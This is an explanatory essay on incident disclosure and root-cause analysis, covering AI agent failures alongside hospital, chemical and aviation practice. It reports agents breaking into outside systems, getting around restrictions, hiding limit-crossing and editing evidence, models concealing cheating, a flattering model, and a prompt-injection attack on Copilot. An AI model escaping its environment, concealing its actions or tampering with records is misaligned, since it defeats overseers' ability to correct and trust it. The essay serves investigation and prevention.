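# Incident disclosure and organisational learning after AI failures

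## Incidents, causes and how organisations learn from failure

Incident disclosure means telling others what happened when an organisation's system failed. Airlines, hospitals, nuclear operators and chemical plants have done it for decades, either by choice or because the law requires it. The practice is new in artificial intelligence (AI). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, still described "AI incident" as an emerging term in 2024.

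After an AI failure, the organisation that ran the system usually holds the logs, the configuration and the record of who decided what. Everyone else depends on what it chooses or is required to release. It may have good reasons to withhold some information, such as maintaining security, protecting trade secrets, limiting legal liability and keeping its staff willing to speak openly. The question is what it must disclose for others to find the causes, and what wrong conclusions and fixes follow when it discloses only part.

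### Incidents, near misses and causes

An incident is an event in which a system causes harm or crosses a limit its operator has set. If a bakery employee puts a "nut-free" label on a walnut loaf and the customer who buys it has an allergic reaction, that is an incident because the customer was harmed. AI agents are AI models that act through tools, such as a browser or a command line, over many steps. If an agent enters a computer it had no permission to enter, that is an incident even if it damages nothing there, because it crossed a limit.

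A week earlier the same employee had picked up the wrong roll of labels and noticed in time. That was a near miss, an event that could have become an incident but did not.

The proximate cause is the last failure before the harm, here the wrong label. Contributing factors are the conditions that made the failure possible or worse. The two rolls of labels look alike and hang on the same hook. The colleague who used to check the shelves now works at the till, because the manager cut the morning shift from three people to two. Management decisions such as this staffing cut are contributing factors just as much as the look and placement of the labels.

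Suppose the bakery now puts up a notice saying that an employee applied the wrong label and has since been retrained. Both statements are true, but a customer who reads them will conclude that the employee was careless and that retraining fixed the problem. The notice is a partial disclosure, an account that may be true in every sentence but omits facts needed to judge the cause.

Fields define "near miss" and "incident" differently. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015), a guide for American hospitals, defines a near miss as an event that could have led to harm but did not, through luck or timely intervention. In *Handbook for Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents*, Wood and Allford (2025) reserve the term for cases where a substance or energy escaped but did little damage. In AI, definitions of an incident differ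 on whether harm must have occurred, and this determines which events are recorded. Sidhu and colleagues found that the OECD's definition of an incident and the European Union's definition of a "serious incident" both centre on harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes events that nearly caused harm.

Near misses are worth recording because they are more common than accidents and do less harm. The National Patient Safety Foundation estimates that they are 10 to 300 times as frequent as the harmful events they foreshadow. That range is too wide to use in calculations. Wood and Allford reject the old idea of a fixed ratio between minor and major accidents, but accept that the same conditions can produce both. In 2015, explosions at a warehouse in the Chinese port of Tianjin killed 165 people. The kind of event that set them off had happened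 there months earlier without serious effects, and the operator had made no effort to learn from it.

### Root-cause analysis, step by step

Root-cause analysis means tracing an incident back from its immediate cause to the conditions that must change to prevent a repeat. Most methods follow roughly the same steps but differ in detail.

Investigators start by building a timeline of the incident and marking the gaps in what they know. They then compare what happened with what should have happened, and must explain each difference.

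The barriers come next. These are the safeguards that stood, or should have stood, between the hazard and the person it hurt. The psychologist James Reason compared them to slices of Swiss cheese, where harm gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. The bakery had relied on two barriers: the employee recognising the right label and a colleague checking the shelves. The colleague's check had ended with the shift change, and nobody had replaced it.

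The investigators then look for the conditions behind each failure, mostly by continuing to ask why. Wood and Allford give the example of a pipe that broke at a chemical plant because the maintenance programme had a defect, which arose because the programme was out of date. Tracing the failure back to the outdated programme lets investigators find the other pipes it missed, instead of only replacing the broken one.

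The next step is corrective action, which the hospital guide ranks by how little it relies on people remembering to do the right thing. Tubing that cannot fit the wrong device ranks as strong. Checklists and software alerts are intermediate. Training, warning signs and new written policies are weak, and unlikely to last on their own. Under the guide, every review should produce at least one strong or intermediate action. The bakery's retraining does not meet that standard, but packing nut bread at a separate bench in bags of another colour probably would.

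Finally, someone has to check whether the action changed what people do and whether that change helped. If a hospital introduces new technology to get staff to use hand gel, it can watch 100 encounters with patients over a week and expect staff to use the gel in 95 per cent of them. To check whether using the gel does any good, the hospital might look for a 20 per cent fall in the infections that staff pass on.

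The National Patient Safety Foundation's rules say that a team of four to six people should start work within 72 hours of recognising that a review is needed. The team interviews the people involved in the event but does not include them. The rules do not accept "human error" as a root cause. If a well-trained person makes a mistake in familiar surroundings, something in those surroundings made the mistake easy to make, and the next person will work in the same surroundings.

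Investigators need logs to build the timeline, a description of how the system was meant to work to analyse the barriers, a record of decisions to examine the conditions, and data from months afterwards for the final check. The contents of an AI incident report therefore matter as much as its existence, because an outsider who has only a summary of events can perhaps redo the timeline but very little else.

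### The trouble with "root cause"

The name "root cause analysis" suggests that an accident has a single underlying cause. The physician Richard Cook called that idea "fundamentally wrong" in *How Complex Systems Fail*. He argued that hospitals and power stations have so many layers of defence that one fault almost never causes an accident by itself. Accidents happen when several small faults coincide, each necessary but none sufficient on its own.

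If the harm in the bakery example required look-alike labels, a missing check and a moment's inattention, removing any one of them would have kept the customer well. The logic of the accident therefore gives no reason to single one out as "the" cause. Cook thought people usually do so because of a social need to blame something specific.

These conditions are often part of ordinary, successful work. Kitchen Soap's *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012), a blog post that applies the argument to engineering, quotes the safety researchers Hollnagel, Woods, Dekker and Cook making this point. The bakery's shorter morning shift, for example, saved money and hurt nobody for months. Such a condition is hard to see before an accident but looks obvious afterwards, and Cook considered this hindsight the main obstacle to investigating accidents.

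Sidney Dekker (2017) criticises the related belief that complex systems would run well if it were not for a few unreliable people, which he calls the bad apple theory. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of course notes on an investigation method that the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, describes a similar problem called "root cause seduction". According to the notes, assuming that a root cause exists gives investigators an illusion of control. They settle on an operator's error or a technical fault, leave out management's role, and fix only the symptom, so the same accident happens again.

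Investigators must also decide where to stop, because behind every cause is another cause. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen observed that they tend to stop when they reach something familiar that they know how to fix, so the end point depends on the investigator as well as the event. Some evidence suggests that companies stop early. In a 2013 survey described by Wood and Allford, European inspectors of hazardous sites said that operators often did not search deeply or broadly enough for causes, favoured technical factors over organisational ones, and limited the remedy to the equipment that had failed. They also said that some investigations were attempts to head off legal claims. These are impressions and not a count, but Wood and Allford's explanation, that an organisation has little motive to criticise itself, is plausible.

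A third-party investigation, by people outside the organisation whose system failed, helps with this, but these investigators have their own biases. A national safety board may favour more regulation, and an inquiry influenced by a union may focus on management's failures.

I think most of the method remains if we drop its name, as its better practitioners have largely done already.

The National Patient Safety Foundation concedes that the term "root cause analysis" wrongly implies a single cause, and tells teams to keep looking after they find one contributing factor.

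Cook also held that fixing the causes of the last accident does little, because the mix of hidden flaws keeps changing and the same accident was already very unlikely to recur. Added safeguards can even make matters worse by complicating the system. He is probably right about exact sequences of events, but the conditions that lead to accidents do recur. In a study of 85 incidents at hazardous-waste sites that Wood and Allford cite, 32 began with a reaction during waste processing and another 27 with a reaction due to contaminants in the waste. The sites shared the weakness of not identifying the waste well enough before processing it. An explosion at the oil company BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, and a blowout at its Macondo well killed 11 in 2010. The two sequences of events had little in common, but neglected maintenance, cost-cutting and poor communication contributed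 to both.

Investigators need to look for conditions that could contribute to other accidents, and any point at which they stop is provisional. A useful disclosure therefore includes enough of the evidence for someone else to continue from there.

### Correcting an error, or changing the assumption behind it

An organisation can identify the conditions that led to a failure without changing them. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished two ways that organisations learn from errors. In single-loop learning, people correct the error and the organisation keeps its present policies and objectives. In double-loop learning, they also change the norms, policies or objectives that produced the error. The infed online profile *Chris Argyris* quotes both definitions from their 1978 book.

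Their usual example is a thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, which corrects every departure from 68 but cannot change the setting. At the bakery, hanging the two rolls of labels on separate hooks is single-loop learning. In double-loop learning, the manager would give up the assumption that two people can safely run the morning, or stop judging shifts by their wage bill alone.

Single-loop learning is enough for most errors. According to Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, errors become harder to identify and correct when the objectives themselves need to be reconsidered or when somebody is going to get into trouble. Subordinates may then withhold information from their superiors or doctor it. Argyris describes the top managers of a large newspaper, who competed bitterly with one another and insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter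 financial information system would solve the problem. A year after they got both, some errors had gone, but the harder ones remained and the new financial system hid them.

*Chris Argyris* notes that Argyris and his associates did most of the research on this theory themselves, which is a reason for caution. But the theory fits what the European inspectors saw, and it suggests how to read a post-mortem, the written analysis an organisation makes after an incident. A list of repairs shows that people corrected the error, but a reader cannot tell whether anyone reconsidered the decisions and assumptions behind the failure unless the document covers those too.

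### Four audiences for a disclosure

The organisation's own staff can act soonest on what an investigation finds. Once they know the findings, they can change a procedure the same day and recognise the warning signs next time, but often nobody tells them. The National Patient Safety Foundation warns that employees who report a hazard and hear nothing back conclude that the report fell into a "black hole", and may become too cynical to take part again.

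Regulators can compare cases across a whole industry, direct inspections at a recurring weakness, and change inadequate rules, which no single company can do. For this they need reports in a comparable form and people who know how to use them. Wood and Allford report that only 36 per cent of the inspectors at a European workshop were confident that they could extract lessons from public incident databases. Sidhu and colleagues likewise argue that collecting reports of AI incidents does not by itself produce learning or reduce risk.

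Organisations that run similar systems want to know whether the same incident could happen to them, which takes more detail than any other use of a disclosure. A baker who learns that a competitor mislabelled a loaf because of look-alike rolls and a missing check can quickly inspect her own shop for the same problems, but news of the mislabelling alone would not help her. Wood and Allford treat the sequence of events and the surrounding conditions as part of the lesson, because another company cannot judge whether the lesson applies without them.

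When an organisation discloses an AI failure, the public can decide whether to keep trusting the organisation and using its products, and can press for stricter rules. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls for an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. The agency's findings would help developers improve their designs, help policymakers write effective regulation, and educate the public.

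Publishing reports can also make it harder to learn from incidents. In 2015 NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel warned that because the agency can release its mishap reports, its investigations tend to become a search for someone to blame. People then filter what they tell investigators, and the real causes go uncorrected. Wood and Allford recommend separating investigations meant for learning from those that establish responsibility, and leaving blame of individuals out of the reports that organisations share. This protects the employee who picked up the wrong roll of labels and gives the bakery no reason to omit the shift change from its report.

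## What an AI incident report must contain, and what goes wrong when parts are missing

At the bakery, an investigator could look at the two rolls of labels on their hook and ask who had shortened the morning shift. After an AI agent fails, most of the equivalent evidence is in files that only the developer, or the company running the agent, can open. Two proposals describe which of those files other people need to see. The first, a general framework for analysing agent incidents, came out in 2025. The second is a plan for investigating serious incidents from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR published it in July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

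### Causes of an agent incident, and the records that reveal them

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. The approach comes from fields such as aviation, where analysts trace a chain of causes from an organisation's practices down to one person's mistake.

System factors are part of the agent wherever anyone uses it. They include the training data and feedback, the learning method, the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer supplies with every use), and the scaffolding (ordinary code that passes text and tool results into and out of the model). In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter its users. OpenAI said that several training changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the flattery when combined. Nobody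 could work that out from the conversations without a record of what changed between versions.

Contextual factors are the task, tools and information involved in a particular use of the agent. The user's request may be vague, or the agent may have far more access to a computer than the task needs. A web page or email may contain a prompt injection, which is text an attacker planted to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions.

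Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent does during the run. Ezell and colleagues sort them into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action, and illustrate them with an agent that adds payments to a website. It might overlook existing code and plan to write a duplicate (observation), or miss that subscriptions require recurring bills (understanding). It might build its own form for card details when the payment company offers a safer one (decision-making), or leave out the code that handles errors (action). "Cognitive" here is a label for visible flaws, not a claim about whether agents think as people do.

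These errors come last in the chain of causes, and the other factors make them possible. An account that ends with "the agent misunderstood its instructions" leaves out those factors, as does a hospital review that stops at human error.

Investigators need different records to identify each type of cause. Change logs and technical documentation show system factors, while the user's prompts, the pages the agent read and the details of its tools show contextual ones. For cognitive errors, investigators need transcripts that include the agent's actions and written reasoning. If a company withholds the transcripts, outsiders can study these errors only by running the same model again under the same settings, which the company would also have to allow.

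Ezell and colleagues test the framework on EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant. Security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. The public advisories describe the attack, but they don't show whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or recognised the commands as malicious and obeyed them anyway. Training Copilot to recognise malicious text would fix the first failure but do little about the second. Outsiders can't judge Microsoft's patch either, because the design of the filters around the model is not public.

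Investigators should not take a model's written reasoning at face value. In one study that Ezell and colleagues cite, OpenAI's models wrote about cheating on a task before they cheated. The study also found that penalising a model for writing about cheating can lead it to hide the cheating. Other research found that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer. An investigator therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model's reasoning as well as what the transcript contains.

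Ezell and colleagues' framework is weakest on management decisions. One aviation scheme they cite as a precedent has four levels, two of which cover the organisation and its supervisors. Their own categories include design choices but have no obvious place for a manager's decision to set a deadline or accept a known risk. Sidhu and colleagues list some records that would fill this gap, including the documented safeguards, the routes for approving work or escalating a concern, and any changes to the design after release.

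### Where the behaviour came from

METR's list of its publications, *Updates*, includes the proposal *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, dated 28 July 2026. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, and misalignment here means behaviour that goes against what the developer or user intended. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely.

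METR's proposal would have investigators establish the scope of the behaviour, including which models took part, under what conditions, which safeguards were active, and how the agent's reasoning developed during the incident. They would also ask whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether several copies of a model worked together, and whether the agent would have gone further under other circumstances. Records of the incident cannot answer that last question, so the investigation would have to go beyond an ordinary reconstruction and test the model in new situations.

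METR also wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the agent's behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address its causes. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. An agent that scored well by getting around a restriction may therefore have learned to get around restrictions.

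To answer all this, the investigators would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would also need interviews with staff, and complete transcripts or the agents' working environments. To estimate how often similar incidents had occurred during training, they would search the training data with classifiers, here language models that apply a written question to each record. For more certainty, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes.

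It is a lot to ask a company to provide training data and run ablation tests, because the data is a valuable trade secret and each test means repeating some of the training. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner. That seems sensible as long as nobody treats the early account as final. Investigators can find out within days whether an agent used an open network route, but finding out why it looked for one may take months.

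### Eight things to include

The two proposals overlap, and Sidhu and colleagues add the organisational records. A reader can check any incident report against the combined list.

| Item | What it covers | What readers may wrongly conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline with precursors | Events from the earliest related near miss to containment, including when staff noticed | The failure was sudden and nobody could have seen it coming |
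| Model version | The exact model, its stage of development and recent changes to it | The problem is confined to one model, or affects every product |
| Instructions | The system prompt, the task, and any instructions in material the agent read | The agent acted on its own initiative, or only did as it was told |
| Environment | Tools, permissions, network access, and any departure from the intended set-up | The agent would do the same anywhere, or only in a faulty set-up |
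| Safeguards active and failed | Each filter, monitor and barrier, whether it was on, and who saw its alerts | No safeguard could have stopped the agent |
| Human decisions | Who approved the work, accepted a risk or postponed a repair | A component failed and nobody's choices mattered |
| Frequency of similar events | The number of similar events, and how many runs staff searched to find them | The incident was a one-off |
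| Remedy and its test | What changed, which cause it addresses, and results from after the change | The problem is over |

An incident report must state the model version because companies use models internally long before they sell them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. If a report names only a product family, readers cannot tell whether tests of the released product are relevant to the incident.

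An incident report must include the wording of the task and the limits that came with it, so that readers can judge disputes over what the AI was told to do. In Scientific American, one interviewee summed up some recent cases of agents hacking outside systems with "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and objected that talk of agents "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind them. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, thought the same incidents showed agents repeatedly choosing useful routes that their operators had not authorised.

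Much of this material should not go into a public report. Transcripts may contain personal data, and the text of a working prompt injection would help other attackers. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what a report should include from what a company should keep for investigators who ask. The report would contain redacted logs, the exact version of the model and a description of the tools. The company would keep the complete logs, the change history and a record of what the agent did with each tool, and could arrange secure access to the model.

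This works only if the logs still exist. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it found a policy violation. It had agreements with some customers to store nothing. Those limits protect privacy, but a company that deletes its logs after 30 days cannot trace an incident to a near miss three months earlier. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage when agents handle purchases or other risky tasks. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a tentative proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts preserving the evidence first, before anyone's preferred explanation becomes the official one.

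Agents can also alter the evidence. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cites a case described by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, in which an agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless. Investigators already check logs for gaps and signs of tampering. With agents, they also need to know which records the agent could write to, so the incident report should include this in its description of the environment.

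### How a true account misleads

A report that covers too short a period can make a gradual failure look sudden. Suppose a company's agents get around a network restriction in 3 runs in April, 6 in May, 12 in June and 24 in July, and in the last week of July one of the agents reaches another company's server. A report on that week alone would describe normal operations followed by a breach. Readers would look for something that had changed that week, such as a new model or a faulty update. If the report included the figures from April onwards, they would look for a cause that had been present for months and ask what managers knew in May.

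A letter to OpenAI from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee, by way of *Time* magazine, as saying that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while", and asks for a list of them. One unnamed employee's remark is weak evidence, but a timeline that covered any earlier related incidents would confirm or refute it. Covering only a short period does less damage if readers know the dates. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), outside researchers received about 1,300 transcripts centred on 7 to 13 July, and Redwood Research stated those dates when it published the work.

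The way an analyst chooses transcripts can distort the evidence in a report. Suppose that agents crossed a limit in 200 of a company's 10,000 runs and tried to hide it in 40 of those. An analyst who searches the transcripts for words such as "hide" and "cover up" finds 50, including all 40 real cases. Four out of five of those transcripts show concealment, but only one in five of all the runs that crossed a limit did. If the analyst had searched for error messages, the same 200 runs might have looked like a configuration problem. Readers can correct for this only if the report explains how the analyst chose the transcripts and how many transcripts there were in total.

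Published incidents have already passed through a similar filter. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 24 cases from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the technical reports that accompany its models) and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. METR included the incidents that public documents described in enough detail, so the counts depend heavily on how much each company chose to publish. They don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, and treating them as a ranking would punish the company that disclosed more. METR also notes that the public material often gives too little detail to interpret easily.

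Even a company's own count may be low. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. A company that counts only what its monitors flag could miss a similar share. There is also no agreed rule on whether the same failure in fifty places is one incident or fifty, so a report that gives a frequency should also explain how incidents were counted.

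When a report leaves out decisions, readers tend to blame the components it mentions. Volunteers and researchers who classify cases for the AI Incident Database have to work from public information, and they attributed a chatbot's offensive remarks about minority groups to "distributional bias", a mismatch or skew in its data. Ezell and colleagues point out that fuller information could show whether the instructions given to human raters had produced biased feedback. Another developer who reads "distributional bias" will examine its data. If the instructions were at fault, it should instead examine what it tells its raters and who approves the wording.

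In May 2025 a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Restoring the old prompt stops the remarks, but to prevent a repeat, a developer has to know who can change a live prompt and who checks the change.

### A worked example

An invented case shows how much difference one missing fact can make. An agent leaves its test environment and enters an outside server, either because the environment was misconfigured or because training gave the agent a tendency to leave whenever that helps it complete a task. Real incidents can have both causes, but treating them as alternatives keeps the arithmetic simple. Before seeing any evidence, a reader gives each explanation a probability of 50 per cent.

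The company discloses that the environment was misconfigured. If misconfiguration was the cause, the chance of finding such a fault is high, say 0.9. But test environments are complicated and often contain faults that have nothing to do with the incident, so the chance is still 0.6 if the cause was a trained-in tendency. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

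(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60 per cent

for misconfiguration. The disclosure is true, and the reader is right to move towards the company's explanation.

The company has not disclosed that the agent did the same thing in correctly configured runs. If misconfiguration was the cause, that should almost never happen. Allow a chance of 0.02, in case somebody recorded a faulty run as a correct one. With a trained-in tendency the chance is 0.4, since even an agent with the tendency will not always act on it. Assuming that the two facts are independent once the cause is fixed, the reader can multiply their likelihoods:

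(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.009 / 0.129 = about 7 per cent.

The probability of a trained-in tendency rises from 40 to 93 per cent. The result does not depend on the exact figure of 0.02, since with 0.1 the probability of misconfiguration would still fall to about 27 per cent.

The withheld fact also changes whether the company should retrain the agent. Repairing the environment is cheap and worth doing in either case, but retraining is expensive. Suppose that retraining costs 50 units, that another incident would cost 100, and that without retraining the incident will recur if its cause is a trained-in tendency. On the disclosed evidence, the probability of that cause is 40 per cent, so skipping retraining has an expected cost of 40 units and appears to be the right choice. With the withheld fact, the expected cost rises to 93 units, and retraining is clearly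 worth the money. Another company that read the partial report would check its network settings but leave its own training unchanged.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, gives a similar reason for investigating causes. A model that takes a bad action may have meant to subvert its developer, or it may have had an innocent reason. A simple filter that blocks certain patterns of text may be enough for an innocent mistake, but a model that intends to get past the filter will find a way, so the developer will need stronger and more expensive protection. The last item on the list includes a test for the same reason. If the agent in the example still leaves its environment after the configuration is corrected, the company has fixed the wrong thing.

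### Why silence does not give the company away

A reader of the partial report might suspect that the correctly configured runs, which it doesn't mention, were not clean, because the company would surely have said so if they were. Economists have used this reasoning to argue that companies will disclose everything even if no law requires it. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* both presented versions of this argument in 1981.

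Suppose that readers would score each company's incident from 0 to 100 if they knew all the facts. A score of 100 means a harmless fluke and 0 means a serious and continuing danger, and the scores are evenly spread. Companies may stay silent but cannot lie. If all of them stay silent, readers assume the average, 50, so every company above 50 gains by disclosing. Readers can then infer that the silent companies score between 0 and 50, so they assume 25. That gives every company above 25 a reason to disclose, and the average for silent companies drops again. This process, which economists call unravelling, ends when only a company with a score of 0 has nothing to gain from disclosing.

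The argument assumes that disclosure does a company no harm, but a report on an AI incident may expose a security flaw or invite a lawsuit. A company with a respectable score might stay silent for those reasons, and readers would be wrong to assume the worst. The argument also assumes that readers know the company has the information. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Ronald Dye, 1985) shows what happens when they don't.

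Take twelve companies with evenly spread scores. Nine have investigated their incidents and know their scores. The other three have not investigated and cannot prove it. Unravelling now stops partway. The six informed companies with scores above about 33 disclose, and the three below that stay silent alongside the three that know nothing. The uninformed companies average 50 and the ones that are hiding something average about 17, so readers who see only silence assume 33. At that point no company can do better by changing its mind. In general, if a share *p* of companies is informed, those with scores below

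100 × √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*))

stay silent. When every company is informed the cut-off is 0, as Grossman and Milgrom found. But if 99 in 100 are informed, it is still about 9, and the companies below it are the ones with the most serious problems.

The company whose agent left its test environment benefits from the same doubt. If readers know that it checked the correctly configured runs and would have announced a clean result, they can infer from its silence that the runs were not clean, and lower the probability of misconfiguration from 60 to 7 per cent. If they think there is only an even chance that it checked, silence is much weaker evidence. The probability of silence is then 0.51 if misconfiguration was the cause (0.5 for not checking, plus half of 0.02) and 0.7 if the cause was a trained-in tendency (0.5 plus half of 0.4), so the probability of misconfiguration falls only to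 about 52 per cent. The expected cost of skipping the retraining is 48 units, still just below the 50 that retraining costs, so even a suspicious reader who calculates correctly would endorse the wrong fix.

AI companies can plausibly claim not to know what caused an incident. The cause of GPT-4o's flattery was not obvious even to OpenAI, and the searches of training data that METR wants may take months. Readers also lack a standard set of questions that would help them notice omissions. Someone who has never heard of a comparison with correctly configured runs, for example, will not notice that a report lacks one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that AI companies do not usually make structured, standardised claims about safety that others could cleanly verify or refute.

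A company could remove much of this doubt, without publishing anything sensitive, by stating for each of the eight items whether it has disclosed the information, is withholding it, or has not looked for it. If a report then left out the result for the correctly configured runs, readers would know whether the company had not checked or was refusing to give the result.

Some outside reviewers already state whether companies redacted their reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risks from agents that AI companies use internally, opens by stating that the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the text notes it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, and that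 it made no redactions. They also state that they worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Readers need to know what the reviewers saw as much as what was redacted, because reviewers cannot report the removal of something they never saw.

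## Aviation: protected reporting, independent investigation and the Boeing 737 MAX

Over decades, aviation has developed two channels for disclosing failures. Government investigators examine accidents and publish their findings, while pilots and other staff can report smaller events in confidence. Both channels existed when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Years earlier, Boeing engineers had discussed the weaknesses behind those crashes, but most 737 MAX pilots first heard of the software involved twelve days after the first crash.

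### Accident investigation under Annex 13

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the rules for investigating accidents in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation. SKYbrary's *Introduction to Accident Investigation* (2023) quotes the central rule that an investigation's sole objective is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Under the *Model Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation Act* (2013), a template for national laws, a final report creates no presumption of blame. The template also counts an event that could have affected safety as an "incident", so in aviation the word covers many near misses.

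ICAO does not normally take part in accident investigations, according to its *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a flowchart from the international federation of airline pilots' associations (IFALPA), shows the usual procedure. The country where the accident happened appoints an investigator-in-charge and notifies the other countries entitled to take part, such as the one where the manufacturer is based. Those countries send accredited representatives, who can bring advisers from the manufacturer or the airline. Participants need consent to release information, and they can comment on a draft of the final report.

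The country leading the investigation must submit a preliminary report within 30 days, which it may keep confidential, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It must publish the final report as soon as possible, and within twelve months if it can. If the work takes longer, an ICAO fact sheet says it must publish a statement on each anniversary of the accident, covering the investigation's progress and any safety issues raised. The preliminary report covers the facts, leaving causes to the final report. METR suggested a similar split for AI incidents.

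Flight recorders supply much of the evidence. One stores data such as speed, altitude and control movements, and another stores cockpit sound. Both run on every flight, and investigators take charge of them after an accident. The airline therefore never has to decide whether an event was serious enough to justify keeping the recordings.

### The manufacturer helps, but does not write the findings

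In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. It is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and regulates airlines. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. It also investigates some road crashes, including a 2018 crash involving an Uber test car.

The NTSB has a small staff and cannot employ an expert on every aircraft, so it relies on the party system. It invites organisations whose staff or products were involved in the accident to join the investigation if they can contribute technical expertise. These usually include the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, and the FAA has a right to take part. The NTSB does not accept lawyers or insurers as party representatives.

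The parties help to collect and check the facts and can submit proposed findings, but the NTSB writes the analysis, determines the probable cause and controls what the public learns during the investigation. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information about a panel that had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight, because Boeing had discussed unreleased details with reporters. The manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, but they also have the most to lose from the findings. The party system lets investigators use the engineers' knowledge while leaving the conclusions to the NTSB, although investigators still depend on the engineers to mention records that nobody else knows about.

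American law also limits how courts can use the results. Nobody may use the NTSB's final report, which includes its conclusions about cause, as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Lawyers may use its investigators' factual reports, so victims can still sue on the same facts. The NTSB may not release cockpit voice recordings, but it publishes a transcript of the relevant parts. If the transcript is not enough for a fair trial, a judge can let both sides hear the recording but must restrict its use. These rules protect candour but reduce openness, since the public never hears the recording.

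### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United crew told their company, and NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says that United's own pilots heard about it. But there was no mechanism for passing the information to other airlines (NASA, 2021).

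The FAA set up a reporting programme in May 1975, but pilots had reason to be wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work in April 1976. The FAA pays for it and offers limited immunity to people who report.

The exact terms are in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Suppose a pilot descends below an assigned altitude by mistake and reports it. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, provided that four conditions hold:

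- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

NASA notes that air traffic controllers are covered by a separate programme. Excluding accidents keeps protected reporting separate from accident investigation, so nobody can avoid the consequences of a crash by filing a report, and investigators do not have to work around promises made by the reporting programme.

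The pilot's proof of filing is a strip at the top of the form with their name, address and a date stamp. Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may telephone the pilot with questions. NASA then returns the strip, removes everything else that could identify the pilot and destroys the original. This makes the promise of confidentiality credible, because NASA could not reveal the name even if asked to. It also means that later researchers cannot ask the pilot new questions.

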